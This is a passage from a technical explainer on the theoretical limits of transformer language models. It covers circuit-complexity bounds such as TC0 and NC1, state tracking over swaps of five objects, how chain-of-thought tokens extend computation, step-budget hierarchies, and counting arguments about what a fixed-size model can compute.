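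*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) largely rules out rounding as the source of the limit, showing that it holds even when the number of bits grows as any polynomial in n. Lookup tables would need exponentially many entries at that precision, so Chiang builds the arithmetic directly. TC0 circuits can multiply n long numbers together, divide one by another, and approximate the exponential function in softmax by adding enough terms of a series, all in constant depth. The paper also uses a stricter condition than log-space uniformity, requiring that a program be able to answer any question about the circuit's wiring in O(log n) time.

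Chiang also proves that the limit holds without any rounding for a simplified network that averages equally over the highest-scoring positions and has no layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in practice. In theory, a network with ordinary softmax attention and exact real numbers might still escape the limit if its outputs for "accept" and "reject" differed by less than 2 to the power of minus any polynomial in n, though no physical computer could read such a small difference.

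### Checking tasks outside TC0

If a checking task is complete for a class larger than TC0, no network covered by the theorem can do it correctly on all inputs. Each entry below states the conjecture it depends on. TC0 means uniform TC0 throughout.

| Claim to check in one pass | Complete for | Out of reach if |
|---|---|---|
| This nested formula, with all its truth values filled in, is true | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
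| After these swaps of five objects, A is in place 3 | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| These two points in a network of two-way links are connected | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| One can get from this point to that one along one-way links | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| This circuit outputs 1 on this input | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Some setting of its variables makes this formula true | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |

The class NL lies between L and P. It contains the problems an algorithm can solve with O(log n) bits of memory if it may also guess, for instance which road to take at each junction. The answer is "yes" if at least one sequence of guesses succeeds.

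Chiang gives a small example of a nested formula: (0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1). The left bracket is false and the right one is true, so the formula is true. Transformers can check that the brackets in such a formula match, however deeply they are nested, but they cannot work out the truth value of such formulas in general if TC0 differs from NC1. Strobl and colleagues list this problem and connectivity among the standard candidates for problems outside TC0.

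*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) uses a simpler argument for one-way links. A program can run a transformer with O(log n) bits of memory by looping over the positions and recomputing values from earlier layers whenever it needs them. Every problem the transformer can solve is therefore in L, so it cannot solve the one-way connection problem unless L equals NL. This argument needs a stronger assumption than the one used in the table, because TC0 could differ from NL even if L equals NL. The same argument applies to 2-SAT, the version of satisfiability where the formula is a list of either-or conditions on pairs of variables.

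The difficulty of evaluating an arbitrary circuit depends much more on its depth than on its size. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d written in its prompt. With 28 layers, it could evaluate circuits of depth 14 with any number of gates. The construction uses hand-chosen weights and a special encoding of positions, so it doesn't show that a trained model would do the same.

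The classes are nested, so the conjectures get weaker from the top of the table to the bottom. If TC0 differs from NC1, all six tasks are out of reach, but the tasks lower down might be out of reach even if the two classes are equal. Even the weakest conjecture, that uniform TC0 differs from NP, is unproved, so constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size might be able to decide satisfiability, though almost no researcher believes they can.

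### Five objects and a list of swaps

Objects A to E start in places 1 to 5. Someone swaps the contents of places 1 and 2, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 5, and finally 3 and 4. A checker must decide whether A ends in place 3. Anyone can do this by following A with a finger. A moves from place 1 to 2, stays there during the second swap, moves to 4, stays there during the fourth swap, and ends in place 3.

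Following A takes one step per swap, and each step depends on the last. A checker with many processors can instead combine neighbouring pairs of swaps at the same time. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the five places, and there are only 120 rearrangements, so a small table can give the combined effect of any two. Each round halves the length of the list, so a list of 1,000 swaps takes 10 rounds and a list of a million takes 20. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, unlike the number of layers.

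With fewer than five objects, counting provides a shortcut. If there are only two, A is back in its original place exactly when the number of swaps is even, and a threshold circuit can check that in constant depth. More elaborate counting works for three and four objects. Mathematicians call a group of rearrangements solvable when this approach works. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) states that the problem is in TC0 for every solvable group and NC1-complete for every other group. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the full group of rearrangements is not solvable.

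David Barrington proved the completeness result in the 1980s by showing that a list of rearrangements can imitate logic gates. Given two rearrangements P and Q, the list imitates "x and y" by performing P if x is 1, then Q if y is 1, then undoing P if x is 1, then undoing Q if y is 1. If either x or y is 0, the steps cancel and the objects return to where they started. If both are 1, and the order of P and Q matters, some objects end up in new places. The whole sequence is therefore a rearrangement that happens only if x and y are both 1, so it can serve as P or Q for the next gate. With five objects, one can choose P and Q so that this nesting never cancels completely, but with four or fewer it always does after a few levels. Each level of gates makes the list about four times longer, so a circuit of depth c log₂ n needs a list of length around n²ᶜ, which is polynomial.

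The checker's task is no easier when the list contains only swaps and the question is only about A. Every rearrangement can be broken down into two-object swaps, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out, and four swaps are enough for five objects. In Barrington's construction, the final result is either no change or a cycle that moves all five objects. One can choose a cycle that takes A from place 1 to place 3, so A's final position alone reveals the circuit's output. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) gives a related example of a machine with five states and two possible moves, each of which permutes the states. Predicting the machine's final state is also NC1-complete.

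If a fixed transformer could check this claim in one pass for lists of every length, TC0 would equal NC1. We can't infer from this the length at which a given network starts to fail, and we can infer little about how often it fails. On long random lists, A ends in place 3 about one time in five, so a checker that always rejects the claim is correct about 80% of the time.

Similar structures appear in ordinary work, such as when a checker has to confirm what a variable holds after a program has swapped the values of its variables many times. Researchers call this kind of task state tracking, and according to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), non-solvable groups are common in it.

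### Bounds that need no conjecture

Some limits on transformers have full proofs. The proofs rely on how little information an attention step can carry from one part of the text to another, and assume no limit on the amount of computation.

Peng and colleagues consider a prompt that lists who everyone's mother is, then lists everyone's profession, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires one lookup to find the mother and another to find her profession. They study a network with a single layer. Real layers run several attention steps side by side, known as heads. If each of H heads returns a vector of d numbers with p bits each, and there are n people and n professions, the layer can't answer all such questions correctly when

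H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The proof models the layer as a conversation among three people. Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen matters, so she has to send enough for Xavier to look up anyone's profession. There are nⁿ possible lists of professions, and distinguishing them takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, two lists lead to the same message. They differ for at least one person, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier can't know which answer is right.

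An attention head works like this conversation because it computes a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another, and each part of the text contributes to both sums independently of the other parts. Faye's part contributes d numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator. With H heads and p-bit numbers, her contribution is H(d + 1)p bits.

A single layer with the dimensions used in Llama 3.2 3B has 24 heads with 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, it can carry 24 × (128 + 1) × 16 = 49,536 bits, which is too few for lists of more than about 4,100 names. Peng and colleagues also prove that, for random lists, the layer is wrong with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n), where n is the number of names and R is how many bits the layer falls short by. For 10,000 names, the probability of error is at least about 21%.

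Checking a proposed answer is somewhat easier. If the prompt ends with the claim that John's mother is a doctor, Faye only needs to say whether each person is a doctor, which takes n bits. By the same argument, one layer must fail on some claims when n is greater than H(d + 1)p, which is about 49,500 names in the example.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not extend to deeper networks. In a two-layer network, the first layer can move "Helen" to the position of the question, and the second can use it to look up her profession.

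In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first unconditional bound for multi-layer decoders, the type of transformer that generates text. They found a task that remains hard for any fixed number of layers. The prompt contains a chain of L lookup tables, and the result from each table, together with a number in the question, determines which entry to read in the next. The table needed last comes first in the prompt, and the question comes at the end. Each position in a decoder can only use earlier text, so the computation at a table entry can't depend on whether the question will need that entry.

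Chen and colleagues prove that a decoder with L layers cannot solve the task if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. One more layer makes the task easy, because each layer can then do one lookup, and the network needs only a number of parameters that grows as a power of log n. With L layers, the size must grow as a power of n itself. For one layer, that power is 1/16, and for two it is 1/256. It shrinks so quickly that, for a model with dozens of layers, the bound applies only to prompts of impossible length.

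The proof again uses imaginary players who each hold part of the prompt. They talk for L rounds, one per layer. In each round, players with later parts can question players with earlier parts and get short replies, whose length depends on Hdp. The players with earlier parts then forget the questions, because positions in a decoder never receive information from later text.

Round by round, Chen and colleagues construct two sets of possible inputs, one with many versions of the tables that come early in the prompt and one with many versions of the text that comes later. They choose the sets so that, for any given version of the later text, all versions of the early tables have produced the same replies so far. Both sets can stay large through all L rounds because the replies are so short. The player who must answer has then received identical messages for tables that require different answers,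 so at least one of its answers is wrong.

This argument depends on information flowing in only one direction. In an encoder, every position can draw on the whole text, so neighbouring tables can be combined in pairs, much like the swaps, and about log L layers are enough. Proving a comparable bound for encoders would solve a major open problem about threshold circuits. The best known lower bounds for constant-depth threshold circuits are barely above n wires, while simulating even one attention layer takes about n² wires, so existing circuit theory is too weak to help.

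### Depth that grows with the input

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that networks can do two of the tasks above if the number of layers grows in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. They study networks that repeat the same block of layers more times for longer inputs, and then derive results for ordinary networks.

One of the paper's theorems covers regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading a text once from left to right. Tracking A through a list of swaps is an example, with A's current place as the state. For each input length n, an ordinary transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can recognise such a language, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers with some setting of the weights can handle any list of up to 64 items, and 80 layers can handle up to 262,144.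 The paper's introduction gives about 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding. Success at these lengths is possible in principle, and a cleverer construction might handle longer lists.

The second theorem concerns whether a path connects two points in a network. The transformer first records all direct links. It then looks for pairs of points that link to a common third point, which gives all paths of up to two links, and repeats this to get paths of up to four links, then eight. About log₂ n rounds cover a network of n points. The whole construction takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers would be enough for 128 points. But it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is over two million for 128 points.

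Extra width is a poor substitute for these layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth network remains in TC0 even when its vectors grow polynomially with the input.

One experiment tested how depth and width affect a trained transformer's ability to track rearrangements of five objects, using the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. The transformers were trained from scratch on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 moves, and each was scored by the furthest move at which it was still at least 95% accurate. One series varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers while keeping the vectors at 512 entries. The other varied the width of the vectors from 128 to 1,024 entries while keeping 6 layers.

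The number of layers needed for n moves was close to 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, and this line accounts for 93% of the variation. Doubling the length of the list therefore required about five more layers, compared with four in the theoretical construction. On this line, 12 layers are enough for about 55 moves, and 24 layers for about 310. Width helped far less, since doubling it added only about seven moves. A network with 6 layers and vectors of 1,024 entries reached about 30 moves. If that trend continued, reaching 310 moves through width alone would require vectors with over 10¹⁴ entries.

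The results fit the theory well, but the evidence is narrow. It comes from one task, four widths, and the best training run for each size. The experiments also can't separate what a network can express from what training finds.

Even if the number of layers grew as a power of log n, one forward pass could not solve the circuit evaluation task in the table, or any other P-complete problem, unless every problem in P could be solved by polynomial-size circuits whose depth also grows as a power of log n. Most researchers think some problems in P can't be solved this way.

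## How written intermediate steps extend a fixed network

A language model can do more sequential computation, without extra layers or changes to its weights, by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. After each forward pass, the software adds the new token to the text, and the next pass starts at the first layer with that token in its input. A result from the last layer can therefore go through all the layers again. In a model with 28 layers, the longest chain of dependent operations is 28 layers for one token and up to 28,000 layers for a thousand tokens.

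In the earlier example with five swaps, the model can check whether A ends in place 3 by writing A's place after each swap: 2, 2, 4, 4, 3. For each token, it only has to look up the next swap and see whether that swap affects the place it wrote last. Since the last place is 3, it then writes "accept". The work per token doesn't depend on the length of the list, so one set of weights can handle lists of any length.

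The content of the tokens matters as well as their number. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, cite an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave the model extra passes but carried no intermediate results back to the first layer.

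### The control unit and the tape

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is similarly divided into a control unit and a memory. The control unit has a fixed number of states and a fixed table of rules. The memory is a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, and a head is positioned at one cell at a time. At each step, the control unit reads the symbol under the head, and the rules determine which symbol it writes there, which state it enters and which way the head moves. The control unit alone can recognise only regular languages, such as the pattern in the list of swaps. With a long enough tape, a machine with a small table of rules can carry out any algorithm.

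The weights of a language model correspond to a Turing machine's table of rules, and the text corresponds to its tape. A Turing machine can overwrite its tape, while a model can only add to its text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, get around this by having the model write a log of changes. Each token records the state the machine entered, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved.

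To write the next entry, the network has to reconstruct the machine's current situation from the log. The state is in the last entry. The head's position is the sum of all the moves so far, and the symbol under the head is whatever the machine last wrote in that cell. Suppose the machine wrote 1 in cell 0 and moved right, wrote 0 in cell 1 and moved right, then wrote 1 in cell 2 and moved left. The moves add up to 1, so the head is at cell 1. The second entry is the latest one from that cell, so the head now reads 0.

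Attention computes averages rather than sums, so when the Turing machine's head is at cell h, the network obtains h/i at position i in the text. The same cell gives a different number later on, which makes head positions hard to compare. Merrill and Sabharwal have the network form the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and rescale it to length 1, as layer normalisation does. The rescaling cancels i, so the result depends only on h. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the head positions agree and less than 1 if they differ. Attention can then find every earlier entry from the same cell, and an extra term in the score favours the latest. The feed-forward step then looks up the rule for the current state and symbols.

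This construction needs a slightly idealised transformer in which attention is split equally among the highest-scoring positions, no position attends to itself, and normalisation can act on selected parts of a vector. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine, given O(log n) bits of precision and no limit on the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal note that such proofs don't show that training would produce the weights.

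### What different numbers of steps allow

Let TIME(t(n)) be the class of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in O(t(n)) steps, and CoT(t(n)) the class that a transformer can solve by generating O(t(n)) tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal prove, for any polynomial t(n), that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME~(t(n)² + n²)

where the tilde means that the bound ignores factors that are powers of a logarithm. The first inclusion follows from the log of changes, since each machine step takes one token. The second comes from running the transformer on a Turing machine. The text has n + t(n) positions, and each looks back at no more than n + t(n) others, so there are at most (n + t(n))² pairs to process. The numbers have O(log(n + t(n))) bits, so the arithmetic for each pair adds only logarithmic factors.

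| Tokens before the answer | What some setting of the weights can do |
|---|---|
| A multiple of log n | Only problems in TC0, the same limit as for one pass |
| A multiple of n | Recognise any regular language, including the swaps of five objects |
| A multiple of n² | Decide whether one can get from one point to another along one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Solve exactly the problems in P |

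Li and colleagues prove the result in the first row for numbers stored with a fixed decimal or binary point. They argue that a circuit can try every text the model might write. If there are two possible tokens, there are only nᶜ texts of length c log₂ n. For each text, copies of the single-pass circuit check whether the model would have written each token at that point. Only one text passes every check, and the circuit outputs that text's verdict. All the copies work at the same time, so the depth stays constant and the size stays polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier proved a weaker limit, the class L, and could not name a concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help. The first-row result is about growth as n increases, so it doesn't rule out that a checker benefits from writing 20 tokens about a particular prompt.

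With a polynomial number of tokens, a fixed set of weights can evaluate nested formulas and circuits of any size. Li and colleagues use one token per gate. For the formula (0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1), the model can write 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which are the values of "not 1", the left bracket, "not 0", the right bracket and the whole formula. Their theorem is a weak model of a fixed network because it allows different weights for each input length and stores the circuit's wiring in them. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem uses the same weights for all lengths, which is closer to how people use a trained model.

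In principle, reasoning tokens can supply the missing computation for any problem in P, although Sikka and Sikka doubted that they could. The dispatcher's checker can use a polynomial number of tokens to confirm that a route meets her conditions. But if P differs from NP, no polynomial number of tokens is enough for it to determine, for every map, whether a proposed tour is the shortest.

### A hierarchy of step budgets

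More tokens let transformers solve more problems, just as more time does for Turing machines. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved this for every budget r(n) that is at least n and grows in a reasonably regular way. For every ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

where ⊊ means that the second class contains the first and is larger. For example, some problem has a transformer that solves it with O(n^1.01) tokens, but no transformer with a fixed number of layers solves it with O(n) tokens, whatever its weights. The theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

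The classical proof of the time hierarchy theorem runs a program on its own text. Le and colleagues avoid this approach because a transformer has no natural way to take another transformer as input and run it. They instead use the fact that transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other. A Turing machine can simulate a transformer's n tokens in roughly n² steps. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problem takes more steps than that but no more than n^2.01, so a transformer can solve it with n^2.01 tokens but not with n. The argument leaves open whether n² tokens also allow more than n tokens.

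Suppose that, on inputs of length n, transformers can solve nothing with n² tokens that they can't solve with n. A technique called padding lets us apply this supposition to any problem that some transformer solves with n³ tokens. We add about n^1.5 asterisks to the end of each input, so the padded input has length N, which is roughly n^1.5. The old method still takes n³ tokens, or about N², so by the supposition another transformer can solve the padded problem with about N tokens.

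A third transformer can solve the original problem by writing the n^1.5 asterisks itself and then continuing as the second one would, which takes about 2n^1.5 tokens in all. That is less than n² for long inputs, so by the supposition n tokens are also enough. Every problem that n³ tokens can solve would then need only n, which contradicts the result for n^2.01. To separate n from n^1.01, Le and colleagues repeat the argument. Each round doubles the exponent's distance from 1, giving 1.02, 1.04 and so on, up to 2.28 after seven rounds.

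Much of the paper shows that transformers can carry out these steps. Attention to the asterisks would normally change the model's results, so the construction makes later positions ignore them. It also copies the vector from the end of the real input to the end of the padding, so the first generated token is the same as before.

The argument only works for budgets of at least n steps, because the transformer has to write more asterisks than the input has tokens. Le and colleagues expect the hierarchy to continue below n, but this is still an open question.

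The theorem makes precise the idea that more complex tasks need more computation. Whatever budget an operator sets for a checker, some problems are beyond it, and training can't change that. But a slightly larger budget is enough for some of those problems, so the theorem sets no permanent ceiling on a fixed network. It also doesn't show that any everyday checking task needs more than a particular budget. Because the theorem ignores constant factors, it doesn't show that raising the budget from n to n^1.01 tokens, or from 1,000 to about 1,072, would make any difference.

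### Windows, precision and errors

The polynomial number of tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's result can be very large. Their method for one-way links takes about n² tokens for a prompt of n tokens. The prompt and the reasoning must both fit in the context window, so even at exactly one token per machine step, a window of 256,000 tokens limits the prompt to 505 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that a better method may need fewer tokens, but they also describe a polynomial number of passes through a large model as probably impractical.

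The construction also assumes enough numerical precision. In the reconstruction of the tape, the dot product for neighbouring cells h and h + 1 is about 1/(2h⁴) below 1 when h is large. In the common 16-bit format, the dot product for cells 7 and 8 already rounds to 1, so attention can't distinguish them. This is why Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the total text length.

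Li and colleagues show that the bits per number can stay constant if the vectors get longer instead, again in proportion to log n. A vector can then store a position in binary. Eighteen digits are enough for 256,000 positions, and each vector in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 entries. Storing positions is therefore unlikely to limit a real model within its context window, though training may not find such a representation.

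All of these constructions also assume that every token is correct. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, software often picks the next token at random from the most likely candidates, so even a model that favours the right token may write another. If each step is correct with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely correct only about 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires an error rate of at most about one in 9,500 steps.

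An error in tracking swaps persists. If the model records A in the wrong place, the recorded and true places still differ after the next swap. Further swaps can make them match again only if the model makes a second error. The model can correct some errors by rechecking its work, but this takes more tokens, and it must recognise the errors.

### Lower bounds for particular problems

Merrill and Sabharwal, in their paper on depth, state that for some regular languages and for connectivity, the number of intermediate tokens any method needs must grow faster than log n. For the swaps of five objects, this holds if TC0 differs from NC1. Since n + 1 tokens are enough for any regular language, the requirement for these languages lies between those two bounds. Adding layers instead requires only a number proportional to log n.

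Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite a 2025 paper by Bavandpour and colleagues with lower bounds for a range of natural algorithmic problems. Those bounds apply to hard attention, in which a position draws only on the highest-scoring positions, so they may not hold for the softmax attention that real models use.

The two-way simulation turns any lower bound on time into a lower bound on tokens. A problem that takes a Turing machine at least n⁴ steps needs roughly n² tokens or more, because otherwise simulating the transformer would solve it faster. The lower bound for reachability in vector addition systems grows like the Ackermann function, so no practical number of tokens would cover even moderately large worst cases. Most everyday tasks have no such bound, so a shorter method may exist even when the obvious one doesn't fit in a context window.

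### External memory and code execution

With external memory, such as files, a model can store results outside its context window and overwrite old ones instead of keeping a log of every change. Each pass needs only the instructions, the current state and the part of the memory in use. In 2023, Dale Schuurmans published a proof that language models with external memory are computationally universal, meaning that they can carry out any algorithm. The context window still limits how much the model can consider at once, but not how long the calculation can be. A calculation with more steps still needs more forward passes and has more opportunities for errors.

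Code execution removes most of those passes, as with the Held–Karp program for 20 cities. To follow A through a million swaps, an agent can write a short program that reads the list from a file and keeps track of one number. The program is the same length for ten swaps as for a million. But if the agent copies the list into the program, it has to copy every swap correctly.

A processor's running time is also limited, so the time hierarchy theorem still applies, but a processor can carry out billions of times more steps than the model could write out in its reasoning.

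### Measurements with and without written steps

Li and colleagues tested the mechanism by training small transformers from scratch on several tasks, including rearrangements of five objects. Some models learned to give only the final answer. Others learned to write the result after each rearrangement and read it back. A third group was trained to predict the same intermediate results but couldn't read its predictions back. This group controlled for the extra information that intermediate results give a model to learn from.

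Only the models that read their steps back did well at the rearrangements. The models without a chain of thought usually stayed near 20% accuracy, which is what guessing among five places would give. Li and colleagues counted a chain of thought as correct only if every step was correct, so if anything, the comparison favoured the other models.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) looked for the same pattern in pretrained models. It used two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and one Llama 3.1 model, all released in 2024 and none trained to reason at length before answering. The models took five standard tests: GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH (harder maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and HumanEval (short Python functions to write). Each model answered 800 questions from each test, or all 164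 for HumanEval, first directly and then with a chain of thought.

For direct answers, a limit of 32 tokens on most tests left little room for working. The limit was 64 for MATH and 256 for HumanEval, where the model had to write a whole function. With a chain of thought, the limit was 2,048. The percentages of correct answers were as follows, with the direct answers first:

| Test | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
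|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Kurtulush had preregistered the predictions, although some results for the smaller Qwen model were already in. Kurtulush expected large gains in mathematics, where each step depends on earlier ones, and the gains were 54 to 68 percentage points. Differences within GSM8K also fit the depth account. Written steps raised Qwen 32B's score from 54% to 98% on problems with one calculation, and from 18% to 92% on problems with four to six. When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems, the gains were still 60 to 65 points, so memorised answers probably don't explain them.

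Kurtulush had predicted that written steps would not help on MMLU, one of the easier cases, and might reduce accuracy by adding noise. Instead, accuracy rose slightly for all three models, and Qwen 7B's 4.6-point gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On ARC-Challenge, the changes ranged from zero to 3.3 points. The models already scored so well there that they had little room to improve, and they may have seen the questions during training.

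The HumanEval results were a bigger problem. The predicted benefit was moderate and depended on the model's size, but Qwen 7B lost 28.7 points, and Kurtulush doesn't explain why. The gain for Qwen 32B is also hard to interpret, since its direct score was 12 points below that of the much smaller Qwen 7B. A 256-token answer gives the model many forward passes anyway, so this test doesn't cleanly separate one pass from many.

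Kurtulush's study is only loosely linked to complexity theory. It classified GSM8K and MATH as P-complete and the multiple-choice tests as TC0, but a fixed set of questions has no complexity class. When another language model sorted individual questions by type of computation, it agreed with the study's labels far less often than planned. The unconditional bound of Chen and colleagues motivated the study, but for Qwen 7B that bound would apply only to prompts so long that writing out their length would take more than 10³⁴ digits.

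In these measurements, writing intermediate steps helped the models most when a calculation had many stages that depended on earlier ones. The measurements can't show how much of the gain came from storing intermediate results and how much from extra computation, because a chain of thought provides both. The models also had to produce answers rather than check them, so it is still unknown how much a checker would gain.

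## What theorems about unbounded inputs say about one model

The limits on circuit depth and on reasoning steps are mostly asymptotic, while the dispatcher wants to know whether one particular checker can handle forty stops. She needs a theorem with actual numbers, because growth rates alone don't settle the question for one model. A lower bound of 1.001ⁿ steps, for example, is exponential, but it is fewer than three steps at n = 1,000 and passes a trillion only at about n = 27,600. "Polynomial size" also puts no limit on a circuit at a single input length, because any number of gates is below nᶜ if c is large enough.

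### Every bounded task is a table

With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a window of 256,000 tokens can hold about 10^1,300,000 different texts. This number is finite, so a table could in principle list the right verdict for each text. Stockmeyer and Meyer, in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem* (2002), point out that a machine with such a table built in needs only the time it takes to read the input. They conclude that any measure of a finite task's difficulty must include the machine's size as well as its running time.

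A neural network can store a table like this directly. Suppose the input is 44 bits, written as 1s and −1s, and an attention step has collected them at one position. For each input the network should accept, the feed-forward step has one entry whose weights are a copy of that input. The dot product of weights and input is 44 if they match and at most 42 otherwise. The step subtracts 43 and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The network accepts if any entry is 1.

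Some network can therefore carry out any yes-or-no check on inputs of bounded length, but it may have to be very large. For 44-bit inputs, a network that stores either the accepted inputs or the rejected ones, whichever are fewer, needs at most 2⁴³ entries of 45 numbers each, or about 400 trillion parameters. Some checks need much smaller networks. For example, 43 two-input gates can compute the parity of 44 bits.

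Most functions have no such shortcut. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that some functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n two-input gates, and Oleg Lupanov later showed that, for large n, no function needs much more. For 44 bits, 2ⁿ/n is about 4 × 10¹¹. A large language model uses more gates than that for a single token, but its designers fix the wiring before training, which can change only the weights.

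### Counting the settings of the weights

A model with 10¹² parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of weights, so the weights have 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) possible settings. If the architecture and instruction are fixed and tokens are chosen without randomness, each setting gives one verdict for each input, so the model can compute at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) different yes-or-no functions. There are 2⁴⁴ inputs of 44 bits, or about 1.76 × 10¹³. A function can accept or reject each input independently, so there are about 2^(1.76 × 10¹³) yes-or-no functions on these inputs. This is more than the number of settings, so there are some 44-bit checks that the model cannot compute with any setting of its weights.

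This proof doesn't rely on any conjecture, and it also covers a model that writes a chain of thought. The weights and the prompt determine the reasoning, so a longer chain of thought adds no new functions. A better instruction hardly helps, because a 256,000-token prompt can carry only about 4.3 million bits and the weights are about 1.6 trillion bits short. Choosing tokens at random doesn't change the result if the checker must be right more than half the time on every input, because the weights still determine which verdict is more likely.

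With external storage, a model can carry out any one of these checks by looking up the verdict in a table. The table of all 2⁴⁴ verdicts takes up 2.2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

The counting argument can also allow for some wrong verdicts. Suppose a checker may be wrong on a share e of the inputs, where e is less than one half. Each setting then counts as good enough for every function that differs from its own on at most that share. There are at most 2^(h(e) × 2ⁿ) such functions of n bits, where

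h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If 1.6 × 10¹³ + h(e) × 2ⁿ is less than 2ⁿ, the settings still can't cover all the functions. At each length below, there is some function on which every setting is wrong at least as often as shown:

| Input length | Share of inputs that every setting gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 44 bits | 1.1% |
| 45 bits | 12.5% |
| 50 bits | 42.9% |
| 60 bits | 49.7% |

A checker that always gives the more common verdict is wrong on at most 50% of inputs. So for some functions on 60-bit inputs, a model with a trillion trained parameters is almost no more accurate than that checker.

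The proof doesn't name any of these functions, and nearly all of them are useless as tasks. A typical 44-bit function is an arbitrary list of 17.6 trillion yes-or-no answers, with no description much shorter than the list. Texts of a million one-byte characters can define at most 2^(8 million) functions, which is far fewer than the number of possible settings of the weights. The count therefore leaves open whether some check that a person could write down is beyond the model.

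A hard function can be defined indirectly, as the first function in some fixed ordering that no setting computes, but finding its values from this definition would mean going through all the settings. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams writes in lecture notes on Shannon's theorem that functions needing very large circuits can be found, but appear to take a lot of time or memory to compute.

### A named check that no computer can always do

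Stockmeyer and Meyer found a specific hard task of bounded size, and the proof is in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis. The task is to decide whether a sentence is true when it is written in a certain logical language about whole numbers and finite sets of them. The language can express that one number follows another or that a number belongs to a set, and it can combine such statements with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". One true sentence, in English, is "for every finite set, there is a number outside it".

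An algorithm for this task has existed since around 1960. But Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a circuit which decides every sentence of up to 610 characters needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates. Each character takes six bits, so the input is 3,660 bits long. They estimated that the known universe has room for at most 10¹²⁵ tightly packed protons. A circuit that makes random choices and has a two-thirds chance of deciding each sentence correctly still needs the same number of gates at 614 characters.

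The proof relies on how much a short sentence in the language can express. For a suitable number of bits, a sentence can define a function that needs a huge circuit and state that the function's value on a given input is 1. A circuit that decided all such sentences would also compute the function, so it must be huge too.

A language model with a trillion parameters performs very roughly 10¹⁸ operations to fill a 256,000-token window. Even at a million gates per operation, that is 10²⁴ gates. No setting of its weights lets it judge all these sentences correctly, however it reasons, and no program it could run on a real computer would help. The theorem doesn't show which sentences a given checker gets wrong, or how many.

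Stockmeyer and Meyer knew of no other case of turning an asymptotic lower bound into a concrete physical statement like this. For more familiar tasks, usually no one has proved such a bound. Much of cryptography depends on 2,048-bit numbers being hard to factor, but according to Williams, no one has proved even that a circuit with a million gates can't factor them. A large model performs far more than a million operations for one token. So there is no proof that a single forward pass can't check, without further evidence, whether a 2,048-bit number has a factor in a given range, though hardly anyone expects that it can.

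### The multi-layer bound at realistic sizes

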